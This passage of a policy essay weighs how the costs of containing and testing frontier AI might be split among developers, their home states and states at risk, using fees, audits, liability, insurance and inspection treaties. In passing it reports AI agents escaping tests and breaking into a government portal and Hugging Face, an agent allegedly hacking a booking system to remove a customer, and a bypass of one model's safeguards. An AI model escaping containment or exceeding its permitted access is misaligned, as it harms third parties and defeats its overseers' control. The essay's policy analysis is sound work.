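Governments face a similar problem. In the example, moving from domestic liability to full liability raises the developer's cost from $20 million to $60 million. If another country keeps the weaker rule, the developer would pay up to $40 million to move there. d'Arge and Kneese observe that even when countries all want polluters to pay, they may hesitate to go first for fear of unemployment or damage to their trade. d'Arge and Kneese add that multinational companies can bargain harder with a government because they are less tied to one place.

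Moving a test to another country can be as simple as renting servers there, but moving a whole AI company is difficult because it needs scarce staff and enormous amounts of computing power. A rule that depended only on where the agent ran would therefore be easy to avoid, so a government that wants its rule to remain effective has reason to tie it to the developer as well.

### Protection abroad and the trouble with weak duties

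States at risk can also protect themselves by repairing old websites, keeping backups and disconnecting hospital equipment from the internet. Suppose spending $5 million on these measures would halve the harm they suffer in an accident. An accident would then cause $600 million of harm, of which $400 million falls abroad. The best level of prevention for the developer drops to $10 million, and the world's cost falls from $60 million to $51 million.

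If the developer had to compensate every loss in full, the states at risk would have no financial reason to spend the $5 million. Under the tax that d'Arge and Kneese prefer, the states would bear their own losses and so would pay for the repairs. The repairs would reduce the harm and therefore the developer's tax, and the developer would reduce its containment to the level that is best once the repairs are made.

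The result depends on protection abroad being cheap. In the example, protection stops being worthwhile once it costs $14 million, and protecting thousands of separate organisations could easily cost more. Those organisations also need to know what to protect against, and they may only be able to learn this from a developer's test results.

A fall in the developer's spending can also be a real loss. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds this in a model of two firms, one that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

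A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The model maker then chooses how safe to make the model. The specialist sees that choice and either adds more safety or gives up. If it gives up, neither firm earns anything. Otherwise, the two firms divide the revenue. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Revenue and cost are in abstract units, not dollars.

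If the firms split the revenue evenly and no regulation applies, each adds 0.25, which brings the product to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the model maker, to deliver at least 0.49. Even though this minimum is below the 0.5 the firms reach without regulation, the model maker can now add nothing, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference.

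Under the formulas of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49, which leaves it a profit of about 0.005, barely better than giving up. The model maker's profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without regulation, and the firms together spend almost twice as much on safety (0.24 compared with 0.125), because it costs much more for one firm to do everything than for two to share the work.

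A looser requirement can reduce safety more. At 0.38, the model maker still adds nothing and the specialist does only what the law requires, so safety falls by almost a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.38. Below 0.375, the model maker earns more by ignoring the requirement, and the product's safety returns to 0.5. Requirements above 0.5 can't reduce safety, though a very high one could drive the specialist out of business.

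Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple form where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist backfires. A requirement is "weak" if it is at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. In a later version, they extend the result to firms that invest in both performance and safety. They find that setting requirements for both firms can also backfire, but regulating only the model maker cannot.

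Stricter requirements on both firms can leave everyone better off. If the model maker has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms wouldn't do this on their own, because once the model maker had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. Since the law lets each firm rely on the other's effort, firms might reasonably ask for it.

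All of this assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product, which there is some reason to doubt. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage, and that the car industry believed "Safety doesn't sell". If revenue in the game didn't depend on safety, neither firm would add any without regulation, so even a weak requirement could only help.

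The victim of harm abroad, such as the owner of a hospital computer in Chile, may not be a customer of anyone in the chain. The risk that a weak rule backfires is therefore a bigger worry for preventing faults that would annoy paying users than for containment that mostly protects strangers. Developers have some reasons of their own to contain their systems, so a weak rule could still displace some containment, but probably less than the game suggests.

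The game fits a developer and an outside tester fairly well, except that its specialist can always supply whatever safety the model maker left out. If Estonia required its testing company to isolate the model and Canada required nothing of the developer, the developer might do less to prepare the model and leave the rest to the testing company. The testing company could make up for some of this with a stronger outer boundary, but not for poor security at the developer, where a thief might steal the weights before the test began.

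The comparison with states is less exact. Canada might relax its rules if it saw Chile strengthening its hospitals' computers, much as the model maker does less when the specialist has to do more. But the specialist can leave the deal, which limits how much work the model maker can push onto it, whereas Chile can't avoid exposure to the internet. Canada also doesn't share in any revenue from a safer Chile. A state of origin may therefore be able to shift more of the burden than the model maker can, and lose less by doing so.

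There is also no regulator above Canada and Chile to set a requirement for each. States that wanted the benefit of matching duties would have to create them by treaty, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes.

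## Charging the developer or the state of origin

Governments could charge the developer or the state where it works, instead of relying on matching duties or on money from the states at risk. This is also the usual starting point in law. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the operator of a hazardous activity is normally the first to compensate foreign victims. The commentary's reasons are that the operator controls the activity and benefits from it.

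One reason to charge the developer is that whoever runs a test can usually reduce the risk for everyone at once, as OpenAI did by giving its agents stored copies of web pages. Another is that a developer that profits from its tests but bears only part of the risk will run some whose total risks outweigh their benefits. The developer also knows the most about the danger. Australia could not have planned for an agent in its Medicare portal, because it didn't know the agent existed.

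These arguments are weaker for testers that earn nothing from the models they examine. METR and the UK AI Security Institute control their own test environments, but their findings mostly benefit others, so charging them like commercial developers would discourage useful work. A developer also has less control over a criminal who misuses a released model than over its own tests, although it chose the model's safeguards.

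The state of origin could be charged because it can license, inspect and tax the developer much more easily than a foreign government can. It will also still exist if the developer goes bankrupt. But unless the state recovers the money from the developer, taxpayers will pay for a test they had no say in.

### Supervisory fees

The European Union already charges large technology companies, many of them foreign, for supervising them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission estimates what it will spend the following year supervising the largest platforms and search engines, then divides the bill among them. Each service's share depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU. No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

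The fees came to €54.8 million in 2025, more than three times CAISI's annual budget, and every provider paid by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission had forecast spending €58.2 million that year but needed only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when estimating its 2027 costs. The EU budget paid another €3.6 million for work the fees don't cover, such as monitoring national laws.

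The Commission collects the money through companies' European subsidiaries. It charged TikTok's fee to a company in Dublin and sent a copy of the decision to ByteDance, which controls the group. It can also penalise a subsidiary's owners. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission addressed its €120 million fine on the social network X to the Irish subsidiary, two parent companies and Elon Musk, treating them as a single economic unit. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to avoid a charge by leaving its European subsidiary without money.

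Charging foreign companies can provoke a political backlash. After the fine on X, the US government complained of censorship and barred several Europeans from entering the US, including one who helped design the EU's digital laws, according to *Soziale Medien*, a report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen. A fee that covers costs is less provocative than a fine, but a government that charged American AI developers such a fee could still face retaliation.

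Meta and TikTok went to court over their first fees, for 2023. Platforms had counted their users in different ways and some had claimed confidentiality, so the Commission used estimates from two data companies. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms, since the bill is divided according to each service's relative size. But it ruled that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and national governments can block, rather than in an annex to its individual decisions.

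The court annulled the fee decisions for both companies but did not cancel their duty to pay. The decisions stay in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct its procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, when the Commission listed 11 pending cases about the fee. Companies have therefore kept paying while they sue. The newer complaints also challenge using a whole group's profits to calculate the fee, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

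The cap would be a bigger problem for AI, because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing, even if it ran the most dangerous tests in the industry. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). With the fee capped at 0.05% of net income, a company needs a net income of at least €22 billion to owe that much. Under the same cap, developers would need combined profits of $134 billion to $310 billion to cover the estimated running costs of the secure US testing centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. A cap based on revenue or computing spending would work better.

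User numbers would also be a poor basis for the charge. They are a reasonable guide to how much supervision a social network needs, but the model that broke into the Medicare portal had no public users. An AI fee could instead depend on the computing used to train a model or the number of high-risk tests a developer runs. The TikTok case suggests that a government should set out that measure in legislation before it charges any developer.

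A fee like the EU's pays for supervisors, but a developer with excellent containment owes as much as one with poor containment, so the fee can improve prevention only through the supervisors' work. To reward care directly, a government could add a surcharge that falls as containment improves, or charge for repeat inspections after a failure. Charging for each evaluation would be riskier if developers decide how many to request, because they could save money by requesting fewer.

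The EU has no equivalent supervisory fee for AI models. The AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help, but does not make providers pay for this. In 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to strengthen its AI Office. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the proposal allowed the office to check whether certain AI systems meet the Act's requirements before they reach the market. It is unclear whether the amended Act, in force since July 2026, lets the Commission charge providers for those checks.

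If the Commission did charge AI companies for supervision, the money would mostly pay for checks on systems they want to sell, not for inspections of the environments where developers test unreleased models. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that national authorities supervise some systems instead of the AI Office, so they would need a share of the money too. The Commission doesn't always want to charge the companies it supervises. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reports that it had no plans for a fee under its law on competition in digital markets.

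### Audits that the developer pays for

A government can spend less by making developers hire private auditors. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on its conclusions.

Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, so even a critical audit may change little unless a regulator acts on it.

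Several US states are developing similar systems for AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, which government bodies can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits that developers pay for. Two California measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who may verify or audit AI systems.

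The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor might damage its reputation but would face no penalty.

A state's audit law can apply to a foreign developer that does business there, but it won't necessarily protect foreigners. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan may never examine a test network that the plan doesn't mention. Chile would benefit most from an audit that covered containment and counted harm in every country.

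Letting the developer choose its auditor is another weakness. If three firms offer to do the work and one is known to be strict, the developer can hire one of the other two without ever asking for a lenient report, and all three will learn that strictness loses business. A public body could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, who would still bear the cost but could no longer reward leniency. Experiments with pollution auditors suggest that such changes make reports more accurate.

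Audits also cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million audit would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales but 10% for one with $20 million. California limits its heavier duties to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. This protects small companies but may leave out a small testing company that handles a very dangerous model.

### Tests as a condition of sale

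States at risk can also make developers pay for tests before selling their products there. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers do this together, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that met agreed safety requirements, including pre-deployment tests and independent audits.

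If a country requires developers to pay for tests before they can sell their products there, it doesn't have to collect a debt abroad. This may be the best way to put pressure on a developer whose own government requires little of it. The country still needs enough expertise to judge the test results, and the developer's payment for the tests may not cover that expertise.

A developer may prefer to stay out of a market, especially a small one. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release a multimodal AI model in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. If the required tests cost $5 million and sales in one country would bring in $3 million of profit before testing costs, the developer will stay out of that country. But if ten such countries accept the same tests, the developer can earn $30 million before testing costs, and the $5 million is well worth paying.

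If the developer does withdraw, the country loses the model's benefits but still faces some of the danger. A hospital there can no longer buy the model, but a criminal abroad can still use it to attack the hospital. A ban on sales protects customers from a faulty product much better than it protects bystanders from misuse.

Common requirements also prevent duplicate testing. Suppose six countries each spend two weeks testing a model, one after another, and the developer waits for all of them before releasing it anywhere. At the earlier invented figure of $19 million a week, the developer would lose or postpone $228 million in sales. If all six countries accepted one two-week evaluation, the figure would be $38 million. The countries could still repeat the few tests where a second opinion is worth the delay.

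The objection that developers will pass the cost on to customers is less serious. A $5 million test is half a percent of sales for a model that brings in $1 billion, so customers would hardly notice it. Under the polluter-pays texts, the price of a hazardous product is also meant to include the cost of making it safe. Small developers would find it harder to spread the cost of testing, and some might give up.

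A more serious limitation is that tests before sale come too late to prevent escapes during development. OpenAI never planned to release the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so a condition on released models would not have covered it. Middle powers could instead require any company that sells AI in their countries to contain all of its tests, wherever they take place. They would need access to laboratories abroad to check compliance, and the United States might well see the requirement as an attempt to regulate American companies on American soil.

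### Liability, insurance and compensation funds

How much a developer spends on prevention to avoid claims depends partly on what a victim would have to prove. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care, while under strict liability the victim only has to show that the system caused the harm.

Negligence is the more likely rule in the United States. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks that under current law, courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But a hospital in Chile would struggle to prove negligence when most of the evidence is in a Canadian developer's logs. Anat Lior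 of Drexel University told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Courts might also be able to infer fault when an agent escapes a test and breaks into a hospital's computers.

The International Law Commission recommended strict liability for the operator in its 2006 principles. States may cap the amount and create industry or state funds to pay what the operator cannot. They should treat victims equally wherever they live. The state of origin still has its own duty to prevent harm, even when the operator is liable. But the principles are not binding and don't set anyone's share. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, they cover only harm through physical consequences, which may exclude data theft.

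Treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents already divide compensation into layers. The table gives the oil limits in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a dollar. The nuclear figures, for the Paris Convention and its supplementary arrangements, come from Tran.

| Order of payment | Oil spills from tankers | Nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|
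| First | Shipowner and its insurer, up to about 90 million SDR for the largest ships | Reactor operator's private insurance, at least €700 million |
| Second | A fund paid for by companies that receive oil by sea, up to a total of 203 million SDR | National cover, at least another €500 million |
| Third | A supplementary fund, also paid for by oil receivers in countries that have joined it, up to a total of 750 million SDR | Cover backed by several states, at least another €300 million |

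For oil spills, companies that use the cargo pay for the upper layers of compensation, while public money supports those layers for nuclear accidents. The nuclear arrangement is partly a subsidy. According to Tran, American companies hesitated to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a federal guarantee for damage beyond it. If a government guarantees the upper layers for free, a developer has no financial reason to prevent damage that the government would pay for.

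The Trump administration's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI developers, as Pringle reports in *Scott Bessent* (2026). He objected to laboratories warning of a possible catastrophe while asking the government to take over the liability, and he said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. His refusal leaves the cost with developers, but it gives foreign victims no new right to compensation and no fund to claim from if a developer goes bankrupt.

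Nuclear treaties also use channelling, which directs every claim to one party. In the hypothetical case, the Chilean hospital could claim against the Canadian developer without working out whether the developer, the Estonian testing company or the server owner in Singapore was at fault. The developer could then recover money from the testing company under their contract, if the treaty allowed it. But Germany and Austria objected to channelling when states were drafting the Paris Convention, partly because it can let a negligent company escape responsibility.

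Choosing that one party would be harder for AI than for a reactor. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The model's maker, the company that deployed the agent and the user might each deserve part of the blame. Tran doubts that channelling is feasible across such a divided industry and warns that small companies that adapt a model may be unable to bear the liability. This objection is weaker when an AI system escapes from a test, because a treaty could make the company that commissioned the test liable.

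Tran expects AI to need a combination of strict liability, channelling, pooled compensation and international risk-sharing, but deliberately proposes no specific institution. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. High minimum insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries, and public funds could pay for losses while private companies keep the profits.

The case for public money is stronger when a government takes part in the experiment. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran considers regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Companies in the EU's AI sandboxes are fully liable for harm to third parties, and Utah's law exempts the state from all liability. Tran argues that a government that supervises an experiment shares responsibility for it, and proposes a state-backed fund that would compensate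 victims regardless of who was at fault. By the same reasoning, Britain should pay for harm caused by agents that its AI Security Institute connected to the internet.

Compulsory insurance could help when a developer is judgment-proof, but it encourages prevention only if the insurer checks what the developer does. The hypothetical developer described earlier has $300 million in assets, faces a possible $1,000 million accident and spends $10 million on prevention. Suppose the law requires it to insure the remaining $700 million of the possible loss. The chance of an accident is 6% at that level of prevention, so an insurer that just covers its expected losses would charge $42 million. If the developer spent $30 million on prevention, the chance would fall to 3% and the premium to $21 million.

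The extra $20 million of prevention would therefore save the developer $21 million in premiums and $9 million in its own expected losses, so the developer would spend the money. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, the developer would save only the $9 million and would keep its prevention spending at $10 million. Insurers have begun to sell cover for chatbot errors, which are frequent and usually limited. They have much less experience with escaped agents, so their first premiums for that risk would probably be rough guesses.

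*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests a fund that bills companies after widespread damage. The idea is based on a Vermont law that makes large greenhouse gas emitters pay a share of the state's climate costs. An American state could similarly charge AI developers for part of what it spends recovering from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could also charge large companies that replaced many workers with AI for some of the costs of unemployment.

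The fund would not need to trace each attack to a particular model, which would help when nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. But if it divided the bill by number of users or market share, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so neither would gain much from better containment. Frazier acknowledges that dividing the bill fairly is difficult and that companies may challenge such laws as punishment for conduct that was legal at the time. He designed the fund for American states, and Chile could set up its own only if it could collect from foreign developers.

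European politicians are still arguing about liability after the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and show that a company's fault caused their harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, now say the recent incidents expose gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets the Commission fine developers, but those fines don't go to the victims.

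Another EU law, which applies from December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software. It would probably not help if a model escaped from a test, because it covers products on the market and an experimental model may never be released. It also compensates individuals, not organisations such as hospitals or government agencies, so a European hospital would probably have to sue under national law instead.

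Even a victim who wins at home may not get paid. If a Chilean court ordered a Canadian developer to pay a hospital and the developer had no assets in Chile, the hospital would have to ask a Canadian court to enforce the judgment. The developer could argue that the Chilean court had no authority over it. The main treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, has limited membership, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

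The problem would remain even if more countries joined the convention. Its main rule for harm outside a contract covers only death, injury and damage to tangible property. The act that directly caused the harm must also have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The hospital's lost records may not count as tangible property, and the developer and testers acted in other countries.

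The oil spill treaties make cross-border claims much easier. Victims can sue where the damage happened and can claim directly from the shipowner's insurer, and the other member countries have to recognise the judgment. An AI treaty could copy those rules. Without a treaty, a government could require foreign developers to hold local insurance before selling AI in its country, which would give victims an insurer to claim against. It could not impose that condition on a developer with no local business.

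### Payment by the state of origin

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires a member state that possesses chemical weapons to pay to destroy them and to have international inspectors verify their storage and destruction. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) rather than for the state paying for the inspection, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of developer-paid audits.

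The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can exempt a state from paying for verification. If members already verify the destruction of one another's chemical weapons under a separate agreement, the Council can limit the OPCW's inspections to complementary checks, whose cost all members share. Routine inspections of the civilian chemical industry are also funded from the common budget, because checking private factories benefits every member.

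The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to pay for destroying their own chemical weapons, but other states can choose to help. The United States and other countries paid for part of Russia's destruction programme. In 2013 Syria said it could not afford to destroy its weapons, and other governments supplied much of the money and equipment. These countries preferred to pay rather than let dangerous stocks remain.

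A further rule covers weapons that one state abandoned in another. The state that left them there has to pay to destroy them, while the state where they lie only has to cooperate. Japan therefore pays to destroy chemical weapons that its forces left in China. This offers a model for AI tests on rented servers. If a Canadian developer commissioned a test in Singapore, Canada would pay for the inspection and Singapore would give the inspectors access.

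An AI version of the convention would need to define precisely which activities trigger payment. These might include any test of a highly capable agent with weakened safeguards or live internet access. States would have to declare such tests in advance, and inspectors would need access to private laboratories without exposing weights or trade secrets. The state of origin would pay for the inspections and could recover the money through a licence fee so that its taxpayers didn't subsidise the developer. Poorer states would need some relief, or they might stay outside the agreement and attract companies that wanted to avoid inspections.

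The comparison with chemical weapons has limits. A stock of chemical weapons belongs to a state, and the cost of guarding and inspecting it ends when the stock is eventually destroyed. AI tests are mostly private, and they will continue as long as companies develop new models. The convention's members also agreed to give up the weapons altogether, whereas governments want AI development to continue.

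A state that pays for inspections also has a reason to declare fewer tests. If each inspection costs $1 million, a government that leaves 20 tests off its list saves $20 million. The chemical weapons treaty addresses this problem with challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site in another member state. If the requesting state abuses this right, the Executive Council can consider making it pay. An AI agreement would need a similar power, because outsiders may see no sign of an undeclared test until an agent escapes.

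A government that paid for inspections at every site would also have a reason to want fewer sites. It might require developers to run their most dangerous tests in a few shared, well-protected facilities, which would cost less to inspect and leave fewer badly configured networks for agents to escape from. But a failure at one of them could affect several developers' models, so the savings would have to go toward much stronger containment at each facility.

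## Payments by states at risk and common funds

A government that can't tax or inspect a foreign developer can still spend its own money on prevention, as Britain does when UK AISI tests American models. Governments could also share the work of testing, or pay into a common fund, perhaps alongside the developers. These arrangements are harder to justify than a charge on the developer, because they can make the people at risk pay to make someone else's product safer.

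### Why a state at risk might pay

Prevention may cost less than the harm. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of doing $20 million of damage in Chile, and a $2 million test would reveal the fault in time for the developer to fix it. The test prevents $4 million of damage on average, so it is worth paying for even if nobody else contributes. If Chile instead waits for the damage and then sues, with a one-in-four chance of recovering its losses, it gets back an average of $1 million, minus legal fees, and probably only after years in court.

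States rarely compensate each other for harm that crosses borders. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, contaminated farmland across much of Europe. Several governments compensated their own farmers, but none obtained compensation from the Soviet Union.

A state at risk may also want a tester it controls. In June 2026, White House officials told the US testing centre CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. A foreign government that relied on the published assessments would have lost that source of information without having any say in the decision.

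Britain had its own information that month because UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. The government used what it knew to advise British companies and regulators on their defences, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A national tester can also choose questions that matter at home. Chile, for example, might want to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in Spanish as in English, or whether the model can break into the software that Chilean hospitals use.

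Some of the benefit goes to countries that pay nothing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as one that everyone can use without leaving less for others. They expect free riding to leave AI safety underfunded, but they also describe a "privileged group" of states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Britain's testing looks like a small-scale example.

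If a test leads the developer to fix a model, the added safety is a public good, because everybody benefits whether or not they paid for the test. The detailed report on the model's abilities is what economists call a club good, because many can share it but the tester can decide who reads it. Club goods are easier to fund, since anyone who won't pay can be left out.

Governments could discourage free riding by giving contributors the detailed findings first. This would be a risky way to raise money, because a country that doesn't get the warning can't repair its systems, and attackers could use its computers to reach the countries that did pay. When G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that the scheme would increase fears of a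 security gap between the countries inside and outside it.

### Whether this rewards the source of the danger

A developer that expects foreign governments to pay for tests has less reason to pay for its own. It may also learn that it can get money by creating risks, which is the "pollution for profit" that d'Arge and Kneese feared. Countries with no AI industry and little to spend would also bear part of the cost. Blomquist and colleagues are sympathetic to treating AI safety as a shared task, but they insist that this must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and their governments, or add to existing inequities between countries.

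Government testing can subsidise a developer even though the money goes to the testers, because the developer gets expert work for free. If UK AISI's tests of an OpenAI model replace $2 million of testing that OpenAI would otherwise have bought, British taxpayers have in effect given OpenAI $2 million. There is hardly any subsidy if OpenAI would never have bought those tests.

A state at risk could follow the International Law Commission's articles and pay only for protection beyond what the state of origin already owes. The states could also agree in advance that a payment waives no legal claims, and that the developer must repay the cost of any test that finds a fault the developer should have found. Chile would then lose its $2 million only on models that turned out to be reasonably safe. But a developer facing such a bill might refuse to hand over the model, as it can while access is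 voluntary.

The burden on poorer states is easier to reduce. A fund can set contributions in proportion to national income, so that a state with 0.1% of the members' combined income pays $100,000 towards a $100 million budget. It can also exempt the poorest states. Poorer states may have more trouble finding staff than money. A small country may not have ten people who can run a long hacking test, and if it trains them, a laboratory abroad can hire them away.

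These replies are fairly good reasons to fund independent tests that add to the developer's own, but they don't justify paying for a company's ordinary containment of its systems when the company can afford it. If OpenAI needs to keep its agents off the open internet, it can afford to do so, and the law gives Chile no reason to pay.

### Testing alone, and the problem of access

The simplest design is for a state to test foreign systems at its own expense. This requires no treaty or agreement on how to split the cost, and the state can start as soon as it has staff and a model to test. The weakness is that someone abroad decides whether to supply the model.

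Access to AI systems can disappear quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees, and it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the bypass minor and said that other models on the market could do the same things without a bypass.

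| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the directive; Anthropic announces that it is removing access for everyone |
| 26 June | Anthropic says it may supply Mythos 5 to selected US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available to the public worldwide again |

Chatham House dates the shutdown to 13 June. Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that it was already removing access, so the removal may have continued into the next day. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Secretary's letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for exporting the models and for "deemed exports", the legal term for giving a foreigner access to technology inside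 the United States.

The directive's wording covered the staff of foreign safety institutes, because nearly all of those staff are foreign nationals, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for governments. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes a blanket restriction that included close allies, many of whom were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Chatham House lists safety institutes outside the US among those restricted. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

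The directive's practical effect on UK AISI is less certain. The institute had finished its pre-release tests before the directive. On 16 June the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, but she did not say whether the institute had lost its own connection to them. It probably had, which would have left it unable to check the reported bypass or test any repair when the British government most needed to know how serious the problem was.

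The June restrictions ended, but in September UK AISI lost access again. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

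If that was the policy, it had exceptions or was new, because UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. American testers may also have finished with Astra before UK AISI started. The official explained that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. A state at risk could fairly say that it needs to secure its own systems too. If the US uses all 30 days of testing that a June executive order asks developers to allow, a foreign tester that has to wait its turn gets the model only when it is released publicly, and criminals can get it then too.

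A testing institute still has to cover its costs when developers don't give it access to their models. Suppose a country spends $10 million a year on a team that could test ten models, or $1 million per model. If developers supply only two, the cost rises to $5 million per model, and the team can't test the other eight even with twice the budget.

A state at risk should therefore secure access before it commits much money. A University of Surrey press release about a paper responding to the June directive recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. This makes sense because Anthropic would have had to obey the US government whatever it had promised Britain in a contract. A guarantee from Washington would need to specify how many days before release a foreign institute gets the model, whether the model's safeguards can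 be switched off, and what happens in an emergency. The US could still break the guarantee, but doing so would do some damage to its relations with its allies.

### Sharing a testing programme

States can avoid repeating one another's work by testing together. If ten countries each buy the same $5 million evaluation, they spend $50 million in total. If they share one evaluation, spend another $1 million on coordination and split the bill equally, each pays $600,000. They also have a better chance of getting access to a system as a group, since a developer that might ignore a request from Chile alone may hesitate to offend ten governments.

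The obvious body to do this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the members confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on the science of measurement at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and that Britain became the coordinator.

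The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025. The first, in November 2024, was a trial on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. The second examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The third tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

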